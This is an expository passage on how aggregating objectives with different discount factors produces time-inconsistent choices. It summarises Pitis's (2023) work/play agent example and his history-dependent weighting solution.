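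For example, Ann and Bob would rather have a utility of 10 today than 13 tomorrow, because the 13 is worth only 9.1 to them now. But they would rather have 13 in eleven days than 10 in ten days. If they average again on the tenth day with the same weights, they will change their minds and prefer the 10. Together they behave like the person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting in the previous section, though neither discounts that way.

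Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a related result for artificial agents that serve several people or goals. His example is an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

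| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |
| Play every day | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis assumes that each goal satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and is consistent over time, and he requires the same of the combined ranking. Two options that rank equally under every goal must also rank equally in the combined ranking. The combined ranking must work for any set of goals and depend on each of them. Value may depend only on the present state and what the agent does from then on.

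These requirements are incompatible when discount factors can differ. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate goals' values. After one step, each goal's future value is multiplied by its own discount factor, while the combined value is multiplied by a single factor. If the weights stay fixed, every goal's discount factor must equal the combined one.

Pitis keeps the other requirements by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. If work and play each start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.9 and 0.5. Starting work immediately is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

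Multiplying the goals' values instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem. Among plans that start with play and then switch permanently to work, the one with the largest product has three days of play. If the agent recalculated every morning with fresh weights, it would always plan three more days of play and never start working.

The drawback of Pitis's solution is that the impatient goal loses almost all its influence. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3 per cent. This seems right if the agent is carrying out an agreement both sides made on the first day, since play has already received the early days, which matter most for it. It is harder to justify if the people the agent serves change, because those who come later would be bound by weights they did not choose.

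Pitis therefore suggests deliberately giving up some consistency by letting old weights fade gradually, so that the agent's present goals have some influence. In his main numerical example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a moderate rate of fading, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the standards of the first day, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the best possible 3.20.
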